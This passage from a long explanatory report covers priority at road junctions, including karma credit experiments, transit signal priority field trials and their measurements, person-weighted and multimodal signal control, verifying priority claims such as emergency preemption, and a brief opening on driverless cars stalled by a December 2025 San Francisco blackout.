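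### How people bid

In the 2024 paper, Elokda and colleagues tested karma in an online experiment with 400 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Groups of 20 played 50 rounds, and each person started with 9 credits. In every round the software paired people at random and showed each person their own urgency but not their opponent's. Winners added their urgency to their score, and a higher score earned a larger cash bonus. Credit payments went into a common pot. In half the groups, a person's urgency was 5 half the time and 1 otherwise. In the other groups, it was 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise.

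Nineteen of the 20 groups scored higher than they would have on average under random allocation, but the median gain was only 5% in the groups with frequent urgency and 9% in the groups with rare urgency. Perfect knowledge of everyone's urgency would have produced gains of 33% and 50%, so people achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. If the two drivers at the crossing did as well, their average cost would fall only from 2.8 to about 2.5.

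People's main mistake was bidding too much when their need was not urgent. Those whose bids were, on average, within about one credit of the equilibrium gained nearly as much as the theory predicts. Limiting people to bidding either nothing or half their balance had no significant effect. Training might make a large difference. In a separate run of the version with frequent urgency and free choice of bids, 28 graduate students from a game theory class had a median gain of 37%, compared with 13% for the online participants.

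Elokda and colleagues also ranked participants by their gains and compared each tenth with the same tenth under random allocation. Every tenth did better with karma except the bottom one, which did worse. That tenth included most of the 23 people who dropped out and whose bids the software then set to zero. This comparison replaced the fairness measure in the registered plan, the spread of final scores, which would have rated a scheme as fair if everybody did equally badly. The new measure is better, but choosing it after registration somewhat weakens the evidence for fairness.

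A simpler scheme might work as well. Each person could get a fixed number of "urgent" tokens for the 50 rounds, much like the weekly credits that Carlino and colleagues suggested. In simulations, tokens captured about half of the possible gain even when the coordinator issued roughly half or double the right number. But the simulated players reported their urgency as honestly as their tokens allowed, so the result doesn't show that real people would do better with tokens than with karma. The coordinator also has to issue new tokens every period, and anyone who spends theirs too early has to wait for the next batch.

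### Sharing computer memory

A memory allocator that Vuppalapati and colleagues introduced in 2023 is also called Karma. It divides memory among users whose needs change over time. Users who need less than their share lend the rest and earn credits, and when memory is short, those with the most credits borrow first. Users don't bid, because the system goes by how much memory each one requests.

A setting called α determines what fraction of its share each user is guaranteed. Suppose two users share 20 gigabytes, and one uses all of it while the other is idle. Then both want everything. At α = 0, the previously idle user gets all 20 and the other gets nothing until their total use is even. At α = 0.5, each is guaranteed 5 and the previously idle user gets the other 10. A program that needs some memory at every moment would be much safer under the second setting.

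According to *Credit Fairness* (2026), however, the formal guarantees cover only α = 0. At that setting, the allocator is the same as dynamic max-min fairness, which evens out what users have received so far. That rule is not strategy-proof, and it can leave a user worse off than a fixed share would. An operator who wants to guarantee everyone a minimum needs a higher α, for which no formal analysis exists.

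### Hoarders, newcomers and second accounts

Hoarding is the objection with the best answers. In the 2022 model of random pairs, Elokda and colleagues mixed patient participants ($\gamma = 0.99$) with impatient ones ($\gamma = 0.7$). The patient participants bid slightly less, built up larger balances and got somewhat more turns. A tax of $0.005k^2$ on each balance of $k$ credits, with the proceeds shared equally, removed the difference. The tax takes half a credit from somebody with 10 credits and two from somebody with 20.

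The commuting model had a more extreme case, in which a few commuters who wanted to travel before the rush hour never needed to bid and would have ended up with all the credits. Elokda and colleagues prevented this by ending payouts to anyone with 30 credits, three times the average. But both remedies also affect people saving for a rare emergency, who had good reason to hold the most credits in that model.

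Credits work less well for people with persistent need. In the random-pairs model, Elokda and colleagues gave a tenth of the population an urgency of 10 half the time, while everybody else had it a tenth of the time. The frequently urgent people won 43.6% of their meetings and the others won 50.7%. A coordinator that always served the more urgent person would have let the first group win 68%. The frequently urgent people receive the same credit income as everybody else but make high bids more often, so their credits buy fewer turns.

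Elokda and colleagues count it as a strength that nobody gains by always being in a hurry. That is reasonable for somebody who habitually leaves home late, but not for somebody who drives to dialysis three times a week. The scheme could give people with needs like that a larger share of the credits, as the food banks' scheme does for food banks that serve more people. Somebody would then have to decide who qualifies, and credits were supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

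These models have a fixed population, so they don't show how to treat newcomers. A common pot lets newcomers catch up quickly. In the two-car example, each car receives 3 credits a round, so a newcomer with none could match a bid of 6 after two rounds. With direct payment, a newcomer has to yield first to earn any credits. Giving newcomers a full balance avoids that but favours people in town for a day, who have no reason to save and can outbid residents by spending everything at once.

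Duplicate accounts could do the most damage. Under a common pot, every account collects a share of the payments even if it never competes, so a person with five accounts has five times the income. Direct payment removes the income from idle accounts but lets drivers sell their credits. Two drivers can meet at a quiet crossing, where one bids a whole balance against the other's zero, and the other can pay cash for the credits later. A rich driver could buy priority this way. A common pot prevents most of this because it spreads the payment over everybody. Preventing duplicates would require tying each account to one person, and a lasting account makes it possible to track its owner.

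Faster software is less of a threat here than under first come, first served, because bids are sealed and bidding early has no advantage. Better software might still help. In the online experiment, the more successful half of participants gained 24–32% over random allocation on average, while the other half did about as well as the lower half would have done by chance. Some of that gap is luck, but the top tenth also bid much closer to the equilibrium. Credits limit what skill can achieve, since a better program can improve the timing of its owner's turns but can't create more credits. But if the best programs cost money, wealth would again bring some advantage. The coordinator could avoid that by giving everyone the same bidding program and asking only whether they are in a hurry.

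## Transit signal priority and what its field trials measured

At the example crossing, the bus avoided waiting only because the coordinator had advance notice of it. Transit signal priority gives ordinary traffic lights the same kind of notice and changes their timing so an approaching bus or tram waits less. The city and the transit agency decide beforehand that buses should go first, so passengers don't bid or spend credits.

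Unlike reservations, auctions and karma, transit signal priority is in everyday use on public roads. Wang, Hallenbeck and colleagues (2007), in *Comprehensive Evaluation on Transit Signal Priority System Impacts*, cite a count of 30 transit agencies with working systems in 2000. Most of the results below therefore come from buses in real traffic, but few of the trials were designed well enough to show exactly what priority achieved.

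### How a bus gets a green light

A transit signal priority system has to detect the bus, predict when it will reach the stop line, send a request to the signal and change the lights in time. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, a transponder on each bus sent its route and trip numbers to a roadside antenna. A device at the junction estimated the arrival time and sent a request if the bus was running late and would otherwise meet a red light. Newer systems need no roadside antenna, because the bus already reports its position to the transit agency and server software can predict its arrival from those reports.

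The signal can then either hold the green until the bus has passed (a green extension) or cut short the side street's green so that the bus's green starts sooner (an early green). Neither may shorten the side street's green below its minimum or cut into the time pedestrians need to finish crossing.

Suppose a signal repeats every 120 seconds and is red for the bus for 60 of them. A bus that arrives at a random moment waits 15 seconds on average. If the signal can extend the green by up to 7 seconds, only about 6% of buses benefit, but each of them saves nearly a minute. If it can start the green up to 11 seconds early, nearly every other bus that arrives on red benefits, but none saves more than 11 seconds. Together, the two measures save an average of about 7.7 seconds per bus, roughly half the delay.

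Longer adjustments would save more time, but they need more notice. A signal can't hold a green for a bus that the system hasn't detected, so the extension can't be longer than the system's prediction window. *Next-Generation Transit Signal Priority with Advanced Arrival Time Prediction* (Cesme, Barrios and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which transit agencies detected their buses only 10 seconds ahead on average. That is often too late for an early green, because pedestrians may have just started to cross.

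### Stops just before the signal

Many bus stops are on the near side of a junction, just before the signal. The system can detect the bus upstream, but it can't predict how long boarding will take or whether the bus will stop at all. If the system waits until the bus leaves the stop, it has only 3 or 4 seconds' notice.

A wrong prediction can be worse than no priority. Suppose the green would normally end at second 0 and return at second 60. The signal extends it by 10 seconds for a bus that is still picking up passengers and doesn't pull out until second 25. If the rest of the cycle shifts back too, the next green starts at second 70, and the bus waits 45 seconds instead of 35. The side street also waits 10 seconds longer.

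Wang and colleagues recommend turning off green extensions at stops just before a junction, or moving those stops past the junction, where boarding no longer affects the prediction of when a bus will reach the signal. On 164th Street, one of their two test corridors, two of the three westbound stops were before the junction. Westbound buses that received priority took 146.7 seconds to cover the corridor, compared with 142.9 seconds for eligible buses in the week without it. Only late buses qualified, so some of them may already have been in heavier traffic.

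### What the trials found

The table converts the main results to seconds saved per bus at each signal, where that is possible.

| Trial | Signals | Comparison | Saving per bus at each signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, Western Avenue | 10 | Before and after | 3 to 12 s |
| Boston, Brighton Avenue | 3 | Before and after | 21% less red-light delay |
| Orange County, Harbor Boulevard | 9 | Before and after, in reverse order | 3.5 to 3.7 s |
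| Salem, Lancaster Drive | 22 | Before and after | 20% fewer late arrivals |
| Snohomish County, 164th Street | 4 | One week off, one week on | 0.9 s eastbound; 0.4 s lost westbound |
| Snohomish County, SR-99 | 13 | One week on, one week off | 1.0 to 2.5 s |
| Portland, Powell Boulevard | 12 | Estimate from logs | About 0.8 s per request |
| Portland, Division Street | About 27 | Off, then on in two versions | 7 to 9 s |

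In a before-and-after comparison, the measured effect of priority includes the effects of everything else that changed in between. Switching priority off and on within a few weeks reduces this problem. Measuring a similar street without priority over the same period would reduce it further, but none of the trials appears to have included such a street.

In Chicago, express buses on Western Avenue covered a one-mile stretch 2 minutes faster southbound in the morning peak and half a minute faster northbound in the evening, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Transit Signal Priority implemented in Chicago* (2016). The variance in travel times also fell by about half. Engineers retimed the signals as part of the same project, which may explain some of the gain. Southbound delay fell by only 1 minute, so the other minute saved may have come from something else, such as quicker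 boarding. The summary gives no figure for side streets.

Boston began testing transit signal priority on Brighton Avenue in July 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports that buses lost 21% less time at red lights and ran 8% faster. The avenue has had a bus lane since 2019, according to Mass Transit's *MBTA works to improve bus reliability in the city of Boston*, so the lane doesn't explain the improvement. The lane probably helped, though, because a bus in its own lane is easier to predict. The reported results cover only buses.

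Orange County Transportation Authority's *Harbor Boulevard Pilot Innovative Transit Signal Priority Study* (2025) covers nine signals in Fullerton, California. Delay per signal fell by 33 to 38%, and trips were about half a minute shorter. The study compared two 14-day periods, measuring the "after" period first, and describes no control corridor. Reliability for other traffic changed by no more than 2 or 3%, and the study calls cross-street performance "largely stable" without giving delays in seconds. LYT, which supplied the priority software, was part of the evaluation team.

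Salem, Oregon, also uses LYT's software. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Transit Signal Priority (TSP) Deployment along Salem, Oregon's Lancaster Drive Corridor* (2026) reports, as preliminary findings, that a route where priority began in 2023 had 20% fewer late arrivals and that 69% of drivers said they felt less rushed. Late arrivals depend on the timetable as well as the traffic, so a small time saving could make many buses punctual or hardly any. The summary doesn't give the seconds saved or the effect on side streets.

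In Snohomish County, Wang and colleagues compared weeks with and without priority. They planned a six-week test on SR-99, a busy highway, but a snowstorm and a timetable change left only two usable weeks. Buses saved 13 seconds northbound and 32 seconds southbound on a trip of about 17 and a half minutes.

Their side-street results show how little such a short test can detect. On 164th Street, they measured delay from video in nine half-hour periods with priority off and in the same nine periods with it on. Delay was lower with priority on in seven of the nine, once by 16.5 seconds. Priority takes green time away from side streets, so it is unlikely to have shortened their waits that much. Ordinary variation between the two weeks was probably larger than the effect they were trying to measure. They found no statistically significant harm to side streets on either corridor, but the tests could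 easily have missed a few extra seconds of delay.

### Extensions that came too late

Data from Portland's Powell Boulevard show in more detail why buses can save so little time. *Modeling and Analyzing the Impact of Advanced Technologies on Transit Performance Measures* (Figliozzi and Feng, 2014) matched bus locations with signal logs for March 2013. A typical signal received about 70 requests a day and gave 21 green extensions and 11 early greens.

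Only 5% of the green extensions came when a bus that had requested priority could use them. Another 64% came after the bus had crossed on the normal green, and 28% had no matching request in the same cycle. Figliozzi and Feng suspect that the signals granted extensions no matter when in the green a request arrived, or failed to cancel requests after buses had passed. About 40% of early greens came on time. Averaged over all requests, extensions saved a bus 0.3 seconds and early greens 0.5 seconds.

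Figliozzi and Feng had to estimate when each bus reached the signal, and the clocks on the buses differed from the signal clock by 3 to 9 seconds. That error matters when an extension lasts only 7 seconds, but it is probably too small to explain why so many extensions came late. Two of the junctions hardly ever granted priority, which the researchers put down to faulty settings. Such faults don't stop traffic, so they may go unnoticed unless the agency keeps checking the logs.

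Signal priority can work as intended and still save little time if engineers restrict it. Cesme and colleagues list extensions limited to as little as 5 seconds and lockouts that block further priority for several cycles after each use. Some agencies also give priority only to buses at least 5 minutes late. Savings may also be small because buses lose little time at signals to begin with. In Orange County, buses waited only 9 to 11 seconds per signal before priority. In a six-month pilot at four signals in East Palo Alto, California, C/CAG (2022), an association of local governments, found that buses saved 40 seconds northbound but only 7 southbound. Judging by the reported percentages, northbound buses had been losing more than twice as much time at the signals.

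### Two minutes' notice

The system on Portland's Division Street predicts bus arrivals much further ahead, up to 2 minutes. About every 5 seconds, each bus reports its position, its speed and whether its doors are open. A neural network trained on past trips estimates when the bus will reach each of the next three signals, including time at any stops on the way.

When a bus is 30 to 40 seconds away, the signal starts holding the green or ending conflicting phases, so it can extend a green by up to 30 or 40 seconds. A custom version written by city staff also uses predictions made when the bus is farther away. At a large junction, it may let pedestrians on the side street cross when the bus is still 90 seconds away, then return to green before the bus arrives. While it does this, the signal is not coordinated with its neighbours.

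Cesme and colleagues tested the system in May and June 2023, with four weekdays without priority, three with the standard logic built into the signals, and then just over a week with the custom logic. They analysed the morning and evening peaks. With the custom logic, average delay fell from 42 seconds to 13 at major junctions and by 9 seconds, or 45%, across all junctions. Ten junctions accounted for 70% of the total reduction. The standard logic saved 7 seconds, so most of the gain came from longer notice and more generous limits rather than the custom programming.

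This study provides the strongest evidence among the field trials, although the periods it compared were short. The project also moved bus stops, bought longer buses and retimed signals, but it did so before the test, so these changes don't affect the comparison. At three junctions where the signals ran the same way throughout, average bus delay differed by less than a second between periods, so a change in background traffic is an unlikely explanation for the result. Two of the study's authors worked in the city department that wrote the custom logic.

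Cesme and colleagues also measured travel times on ten side-street approaches. In the morning, none changed by more than 3 seconds. In the evening, the largest increase was 6 seconds, and two approaches became 16 to 22 seconds faster. They counted how often a green ended before the queue had cleared. For through traffic on side streets in the two-hour evening peak, this rose from 19.2 times to 22.1 with the custom logic and 25.6 with the standard logic. Side-street drivers therefore lost something in the evening, even though their average travel times barely changed. The custom logic was better than the standard logic for both buses and side-street drivers.

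### Signal plans built for priority

Longer notice can't remove all the delay if the signal has little freedom to act on it. Most main roads in the United States have coordinated signals, which share a fixed cycle. These cycles tend to be long, so buses face long reds. Each priority action also puts a signal out of step with its neighbours, which is one reason engineers keep the actions short.

Furth, Saeidi-Razavi and colleagues (2025), in *TSP-Friendly Underlying Traffic Signal Control*, simulated an alternative at four sites in Boston. They first added priority to the existing signal plans, then combined it with new plans designed around the buses. The table gives the average bus delay per signal in seconds.

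| Site | Signals | Existing plan | With priority | With priority and a new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Line Way at D Street | 1 | 45 | 32 | 4.5 |
| Tremont Street | 5 | 20 | 15 | 8.6 |
| South Huntington Avenue | 2 | 22 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Washington Street | 2 | 21 | 15 | 8 |

The combination cut bus delay 2.0 to 3.1 times as much as priority alone did. Average delay for all vehicles fell or stayed the same at every site.

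Before the change, buses on a dedicated road at D Street had one short green in each 110-second cycle. Under the new plan, D Street stays green until a detector 12 seconds' travel upstream registers a bus. The signal then begins to switch if D Street has been green long enough, and the bus's green usually starts 11.5 seconds after detection, just as the bus arrives. On Tremont Street, the new plan gives buses two chances per cycle to turn in from a side street, then times the next signals to match the bus's progress, including its time at the stop.

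On South Huntington Avenue and Washington Street, the old plans stopped all traffic while pedestrians crossed. The new plans let people cross alongside traffic moving in the same direction. On South Huntington Avenue, this cut the signal cycle from between 100 and 134 seconds to between 40 and 68, and pedestrian delay fell by 62% in simulations. But pedestrians face more turning cars under the new plans. Furth and colleagues kept these conflicts within Boston's limits, but the limits apply per cycle, so a shorter cycle can meet them even if just as many cars turn across the crossing each hour. The simulations did not measure injuries.

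Furth and colleagues conclude that the signal plan matters more than priority itself, but they can't quite show that, because they didn't simulate the new plans without priority to measure how much each contributed. They also moved bus stops to the far side at both of these sites and added short turning lanes on South Huntington Avenue, and these changes help buses too.

Furth and colleagues report that San Francisco's light rail had signal priority for years with little benefit. In 2017, the city retimed its signals to follow the trains, and average delay fell from 32 to 12 seconds per signal. In Zurich, where trams have almost no delay at most junctions, the city's own traffic engineers design priority into each signal. In most US cities, one group of specialists times the signals for cars, and another adds priority later but has no authority to change the timing plan.

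### Saving per bus and saving per traveller

When each bus finishes its trip sooner, the transit agency may be able to run the same service with fewer vehicle-hours. Cesme and colleagues estimate that the 8.2 minutes saved per round trip on Division Street would be worth about $650,000 a year. A passenger who rides a third of the way in one direction saves only a little over 80 seconds, plus whatever they gain from buses arriving at more regular intervals.

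Bus-News' *MBTA to expand transit signal priority rollout for buses in Boston* reports a combined saving of 110 minutes of bus time each weekday at three signals. If 400 buses a day used those signals, each would save an average of 16.5 seconds. Passengers' combined saving would be much larger, because everyone on board saves those seconds.

Other road users have to be counted as well. Figliozzi and Feng estimate the extra delay in one side-street lane as

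$$\frac{q_1 q_2}{2(q_2 - q_1)}\left(2RT + T^2\right)$$

where $q_1$ is the rate at which cars arrive, $q_2$ is the rate at which a queue moves off on green, $R$ is the normal red and $T$ is the extra red. For cars on the bus's own road, the same formula with a minus sign before $T^2$ gives the time saved. Suppose the red lasts 60 seconds, the signal starts the bus's green 11 seconds early, and a queue moves off at 1,800 cars an hour. A side-street lane with 400 cars an hour loses about 103 vehicle-seconds. A lane on the bus's road with 600 cars an hour gains about 150. A bus with 12 people on board gains at most 132 person-seconds.

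The cars beside the bus can therefore gain more than the people on it. When Figliozzi and Feng counted those cars, they found a clear net gain from early greens at every junction on Powell Boulevard, while green extensions had a net effect near zero. When they left the cars out, extensions delayed the side street more than they helped bus passengers at every junction. Early greens did so only at junctions with heavy side-street traffic. Leaving the cars out is the better test of bus priority, because if drivers on the main road deserve a longer green, engineers can give it to them in every cycle, without waiting for a bus. Figliozzi and Feng's estimates assume one person in each car.

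A large saving per bus can also almost disappear in an average over all travellers. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of 164th Street, 18 buses ran in three hours among about 5,000 other vehicles. They assumed 12 people per bus and 1.2 per other vehicle, which made bus passengers about 3.5% of travellers. If each bus passenger saved 10 seconds, the average traveller would save about a third of a second. The average saving in the simulation was 0.1 seconds.

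Wang and colleagues calculate from such averages that priority saves 336,766 person-hours a year on the two corridors, but they make two errors. A saving of 0.1 seconds for 28,857 people is 48 person-minutes, which they count as 48 person-hours. They also use a saving of 0.2 seconds on SR-99, where their simulations show 0.02. Correcting both errors reduces the total to roughly 800 person-hours a year. Even that is uncertain, since priority increased average delay in three of the ten SR-99 runs and reduced it in only four.

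## Deciding which requests for priority to grant

A traffic signal that one bus passes each hour can grant every request for priority. On a busy corridor, buses arrive every few minutes from several directions, and trams, trucks, ambulances and pedestrians may need the same seconds of green light. The city then needs a rule for choosing among requests and a way to check that they are accurate.

### Priority for late buses only

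Under absolute priority, a traffic signal gives every approaching bus a green light. Under conditional priority, it does so only for buses that meet some condition, usually that they are running late. *Conditional Bus Priority at Signalized Intersections* (Furth and Muller, 2000) compared both with no priority in Eindhoven, the Netherlands. A computer on each bus checked its position against the timetable and requested a green light when the bus was late. Furth and Muller filmed the busiest junction on the route to measure the delay to all traffic.

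The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Conditional Bus Priority at Signalized Intersections* (2000) reports that buses in the three-day test lost an average of 27 seconds without priority and 3 seconds with absolute priority. Absolute priority added 40 seconds of delay per vehicle in the three busiest hours, while conditional priority added almost none. Conditional priority let 74% of late buses through without delay, compared with 90% of all buses under absolute priority.

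If a bus carries 40 people, getting it through 24 seconds sooner saves 960 person-seconds. If a car carries 1.25 people, delaying it by 40 seconds loses 50 person-seconds. By this rough count, absolute priority loses more time than it saves when it delays more than 19 cars for each bus, which is very likely at a busy junction.

Conditional priority also makes buses more punctual, because it speeds up late buses but not early ones. In Eindhoven, buses with conditional priority were rarely more than 1 minute early or 2 minutes late. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Integrating Bus Service Planning with Analysis, Operational Control, and Performance Monitoring* describes a companion study at one junction. On the day with conditional priority, the middle 70% of buses ran between 1.0 minutes early and 2.2 minutes late, compared with 3.3 minutes early and 2.5 minutes late without it. Most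 of that improvement is at the early end. Early buses got no priority on either day, so other differences between the days probably contributed. In a simulated route, conditional priority narrowed the range from 3.5 minutes either way to 1.9. When early buses were also held at stops until their departure time, the range was from on time to 2.0 minutes late.

How well the test works depends on the timetable, which the transit agency writes. If the agency schedules trips too tightly, nearly every bus is late and conditional priority turns into absolute priority. If it schedules them too loosely, few buses qualify. In later lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Furth calls pre-emption, which gives the bus a green regardless of other traffic, "too blunt" and cautious priority "almost useless".

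### Weighting vehicles by their passengers

A late bus may be nearly empty. Christofa, Aboudolas and Skabardonis (2013), in *Arterial Traffic Signal Optimization*, therefore choose green times that minimise the delay to people rather than to vehicles:

$$\min \sum_{r=1}^{2}\Big[\sum_a o_a\,d_a^r+\sum_b o_b^r\,(1+\delta_b^r)\,d_b^r\Big]$$

Here $d_a^r$ and $d_b^r$ are the delays of car $a$ and bus $b$ at junction $r$, $o$ is the number of people on board, and $\delta$ is an extra weight for a bus that is behind schedule. The sum covers two neighbouring junctions, so getting a bus through one green only for it to wait at the next red does not improve the result. Once the controller has timed one pair of junctions, it moves on to the next pair. Each green has a minimum and a maximum length, and the total length of the signal cycle is fixed.

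Suppose an on-time bus with 40 passengers meets a late one with 25, and either would wait equally long if it went second. Without the extra weight, the fuller bus goes first. With $\delta = 1$, the late bus counts as 50 people and goes first. The order switches at $\delta = 0.6$, so the city has to decide whether to set $\delta$ above or below that value.

Christofa and colleagues tested the method on a model of four junctions on San Pablo Avenue in Berkeley, California, with 24 buses an hour, some on crossing routes. They assumed 40 people in every bus and 1.25 in every car. The table compares the results with those from the same controller counting all vehicles equally.

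| Test | Delay to bus passengers | Delay to people in cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five signal cycles, exact arrival times known | −9.7% | +1.5% | −2.7% |
| One hour, predicted arrival times | −2.2% | −1.9% | −2.0% |
| One hour, every bus late and counted double | −2.9% | −1.8% | −2.1% |

The savings are small for a rule that counts a bus as 32 cars. In the first test, switching from fixed timings to a controller that responded to traffic had already cut total delay by 23%, far more than the passenger weights added. In the hour-long tests, people in cars also gained, even though the controller used for comparison was designed to minimise vehicle delay. Christofa and colleagues attribute this partly to cars sharing the buses' green lights and partly to errors in predicting arrivals, which could be as large as the effect.

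The formula also counts only people on board. A nearly empty bus on its way to a crowded stop gets little weight, even though delaying it also delays everyone waiting there. The sum leaves out pedestrians at the junction, who affect the result only through the minimum green times. These give them long enough to cross but don't shorten their wait.

### When requests conflict

*Person-based traffic responsive signal control optimization* (Christofa, Papamichail and Skabardonis, 2013) applies the same idea to a single junction where bus routes cross. Other coordinators grant requests in order of arrival, or by fixed ranks that always put one class of traveller before another. The choice of rule can matter a great deal even with only four requests.

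Suppose two buses use the east–west road and a tram uses the north–south road. Pedestrians walk alongside the tram. A bus or tram needs 5 seconds of green, the pedestrians need 15, and switching the green from one road to the other takes another 5. The coordinator has everyone's arrival time in advance and can start with either road. Under fixed ranks, the tram comes first, then the buses, then the pedestrians. Joint optimisation considers all the requests together and minimises total person-seconds. The last three columns give each party's wait in seconds.

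| | People | Arrives at second | Arrival order | Fixed ranks | Joint optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Pedestrians | 5 | 2 | 8 | 28 | 28 |
| Tram | 100 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bus 2 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, person-seconds | | | 840 | 650 | 440 |

Under fixed ranks, bus 1 waits at a red light for 17 seconds to save the tram 3 seconds. Joint optimisation avoids that, but it makes the pedestrians wait 20 seconds longer than they would if requests were granted in order of arrival. The best plan would let the pedestrians walk first only if there were at least 17 of them.

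Arrival order has a different weakness, because it favors whoever can send a request from farthest away. A bus that software tracks from two minutes out, like those on Portland's Division Street, could get the green light before a tram that a detector registers ten seconds from the junction. *Bus Priority Procedure for Signalized Intersections Based on Bus Occupancy and Delay*, by Schmidt, Steinmetz and Margreiter, proposes ranking buses by how late and how full they are instead. In simulations, this procedure showed the potential to greatly reduce travel time and queues, with only temporary harm to other traffic.

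Joint optimisation needs more information. *PAMSCOD*, an early version by He, Head and Ding, used data from connected vehicles to identify groups of vehicles and time the signals for them. Christofa and colleagues objected that it needed too many connected vehicles and took too long to compute. He, Head and Ding's *Multi-modal traffic signal control with priority, signal actuation and coordination* (2014) instead used individual requests, including those from pedestrians. In simulation, this method reduced average delay for buses, pedestrians and cars compared with standard bus priority, especially in heavy traffic with many bus requests.

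The University of Arizona's *Multi-Modal Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (2016) describes a similar method that engineers installed at real junctions in Arizona. Each vehicle's request gives its class, its lane and the time it expects to arrive. A roadside computer looks two signal cycles ahead and recalculates the timings whenever a request arrives, changes or ends. In essence, it minimises

$$\alpha\sum_m w_m\sum_j d_{jm}+\beta\sum_{k,p}c_p^k$$

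where $d_{jm}$ is the delay to request $j$ from class $m$, and $w_m$ is the weight the city gives that class. The second term, $c_p^k$, is the delay to imaginary vehicles that stand in for the green wave along the main road. Disrupting the wave therefore has a cost, but the computer can still do it when the real requests matter more.

The weights can differ from street to street. The project's plans put trucks ahead of buses and pedestrians on a road serving warehouses and behind them in a residential area, with emergency vehicles and rail crossings first in both places. But every vehicle in a class has the same weight, so an empty bus counts as much as a full one.

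### What the tests showed

The project simulated six junctions in Anthem, Arizona, first with priority for buses only and then for buses and trucks. Trucks made up 2% of traffic. The table gives the change in average delay compared with ordinary signals that respond to traffic.

| | Buses only | Buses and trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound buses | −43.8% | −29.4% |
| Westbound buses | −32.1% | −24.1% |
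| Trucks | – | −9.1% |
| Other vehicles | −0.6% | +9.8% |

Giving trucks priority reduced the buses' time savings by roughly a third, though the exact loss is uncertain because the two sets of runs had somewhat different baselines. The average truck saved 1.8 seconds, while the average other vehicle lost 2.1. There were about 49 other vehicles for every truck, so together they lost roughly 100 seconds for every 1.8 a truck saved, if the two averages cover comparable stretches of road.

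The field tests were too small to show such conflicts. In Anthem, two buses and two trucks made ten round trips with priority on one day and ten without it on the next. With priority, average travel time was 10.3% shorter for the buses and 3.8% shorter for the trucks. But on the day without priority, pedestrians stopped a truck on three of the round trips at a crossing that takes 45 seconds to clear, which may account for some of the trucks' gain.

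In California, the project tested a different version at 11 junctions on El Camino Real. This version adjusts existing signal plans. Trips took 7.4% less time with priority on than on the same weekday a week earlier. As of May 2025, Caltrans' *Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Application Development* (2025) described a project to document the test-bed software so that the state could deploy the system more widely. That project was due to end in December 2026.

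### Checking that a claim is true

In the California tests, researchers and state employees drove five ordinary cars, each with a radio programmed to identify it as a bus, a truck or a car. The signals gave priority to the cars identified as buses and trucks. This was a sensible way to run a test, but it also showed that a car could get a longer green light if its radio identified it as a bus.

False claims are most dangerous with emergency vehicles, whose requests override all others. HMP Global Learning Network's *Emergency Vehicle Driving and Traffic Preemption* describes systems in which a radio or flashing strobe on the vehicle takes control of the traffic lights ahead. If the receiver responds to any strobe with the right flash, a commuter who buys the same device can control the lights too.

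Since 2005, US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 39) has made it a crime to knowingly sell such a device to a "nonqualifying user", punishable by up to a year in prison. A nonqualifying user who operates one without authorisation faces up to six months. Qualifying users are people acting for public agencies, or for companies legally authorised to provide services such as fire protection, ambulances, public transport or road maintenance for a government.

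The ban restricts who may have the device but does not address whether a particular request is justified. A fire crew that turns the lights green when there is no emergency is still a qualifying user. The law also fits newer systems poorly, because it covers "any mechanism" that can change a signal's timing. Read literally, that could include a freight company's radio, and a freight company qualifies only if it is providing authorised services for a government.

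Digital certificates could block many false claims automatically. In the Arizona design, each vehicle must carry a certificate listing the kinds of priority it may request, but the project never used these certificates. A valid certificate can show that a vehicle is a bus, but not that the bus is late or full. The transit agency can check lateness against its own tracking data, and dispatch records can show whether an ambulance was on a call. The number of people in a private car is much harder to verify.

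Unchecked claims lose their value as more people make them. Suppose two vehicles meet at a crossing, a vehicle that claims priority goes ahead of one that doesn't, and a coin toss settles ties. If a share $q$ of other vehicles claims priority, the chances of going first are

$$P(\text{claim}) = 1-\frac{q}{2}, \qquad P(\text{no claim}) = \frac{1-q}{2}$$

A simple rule lets a vehicle that claims priority go before one that doesn't, and settles ties with a coin toss. When one vehicle in a thousand claims priority, an ambulance that claims it goes first 99.95% of the time. That falls to 75% when half of all vehicles claim priority, and to 50% when all of them do. But however many others claim priority, claiming it raises a driver's chance of going first by 50 percentage points, so nothing in the rule stops the number of claims from rising until the ambulance has no advantage.

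Auctions and credits discourage excessive claims by making claimants spend money or credits on each one. Free claims need a check, a penalty or a limit on how many each person can make, and a limit is hard to enforce where one person can hold several accounts, as on many computing platforms. In the Arizona simulation, trucks with genuine claims still reduced the benefit of priority for buses, which suggests that a check alone isn't enough.

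### People who cannot send requests

Most road users have no radio that can ask for priority. The Arizona software estimates where cars without one are from the movements of connected vehicles and from detectors in the road. In simulations of one junction with every vehicle connected, total delay was 10% lower than under ordinary responsive signals in moderate traffic and 15% lower in heavy traffic. With only a quarter connected, it was 0.8% higher in moderate traffic and 12% lower in heavy traffic. The results combine both groups, so they don't show whether unconnected drivers waited longer.

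Pedestrians can make a request by pressing the button at the crossing or by using a phone app, which sends the request when the phone points along the crosswalk. In a mode for people with impaired vision or mobility, holding a finger anywhere on the screen for three seconds also sends it. With either method, pedestrians can only request a walk signal at some point in the cycle. The project mentions that pedestrian requests could also be used to shorten waits, but it tested only whether the app worked and didn't measure how long pedestrians waited.

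The project postponed its plans for cyclists' requests, as well as its plans to give pedestrians extra crossing time in bad weather. A cyclist in the traffic lane may have to rely on a detector designed for cars, or get off and press the pedestrian button.

Giving people a radio or an app would not solve this, because children and people without a suitable phone would still be left out. A city could instead set a maximum wait for every crossing, like the lock that Au and colleagues added to automated junctions. Or it could extend the Arizona system's method, which uses imaginary vehicles to represent the green wave, by adding imaginary pedestrians to represent people waiting to cross. Their weight would grow the longer the walk signal had been off. Nobody would need to send a request, but the city would have to decide how much weight to give a waiting pedestrian relative to a bus passenger.

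## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Driverless cars send questions their software can't settle to remote staff, and sometimes have to wait for an answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to more of these questions than the staff could keep up with. Cars stood in the road until someone answered, and people who weren't using the service got stuck behind them.

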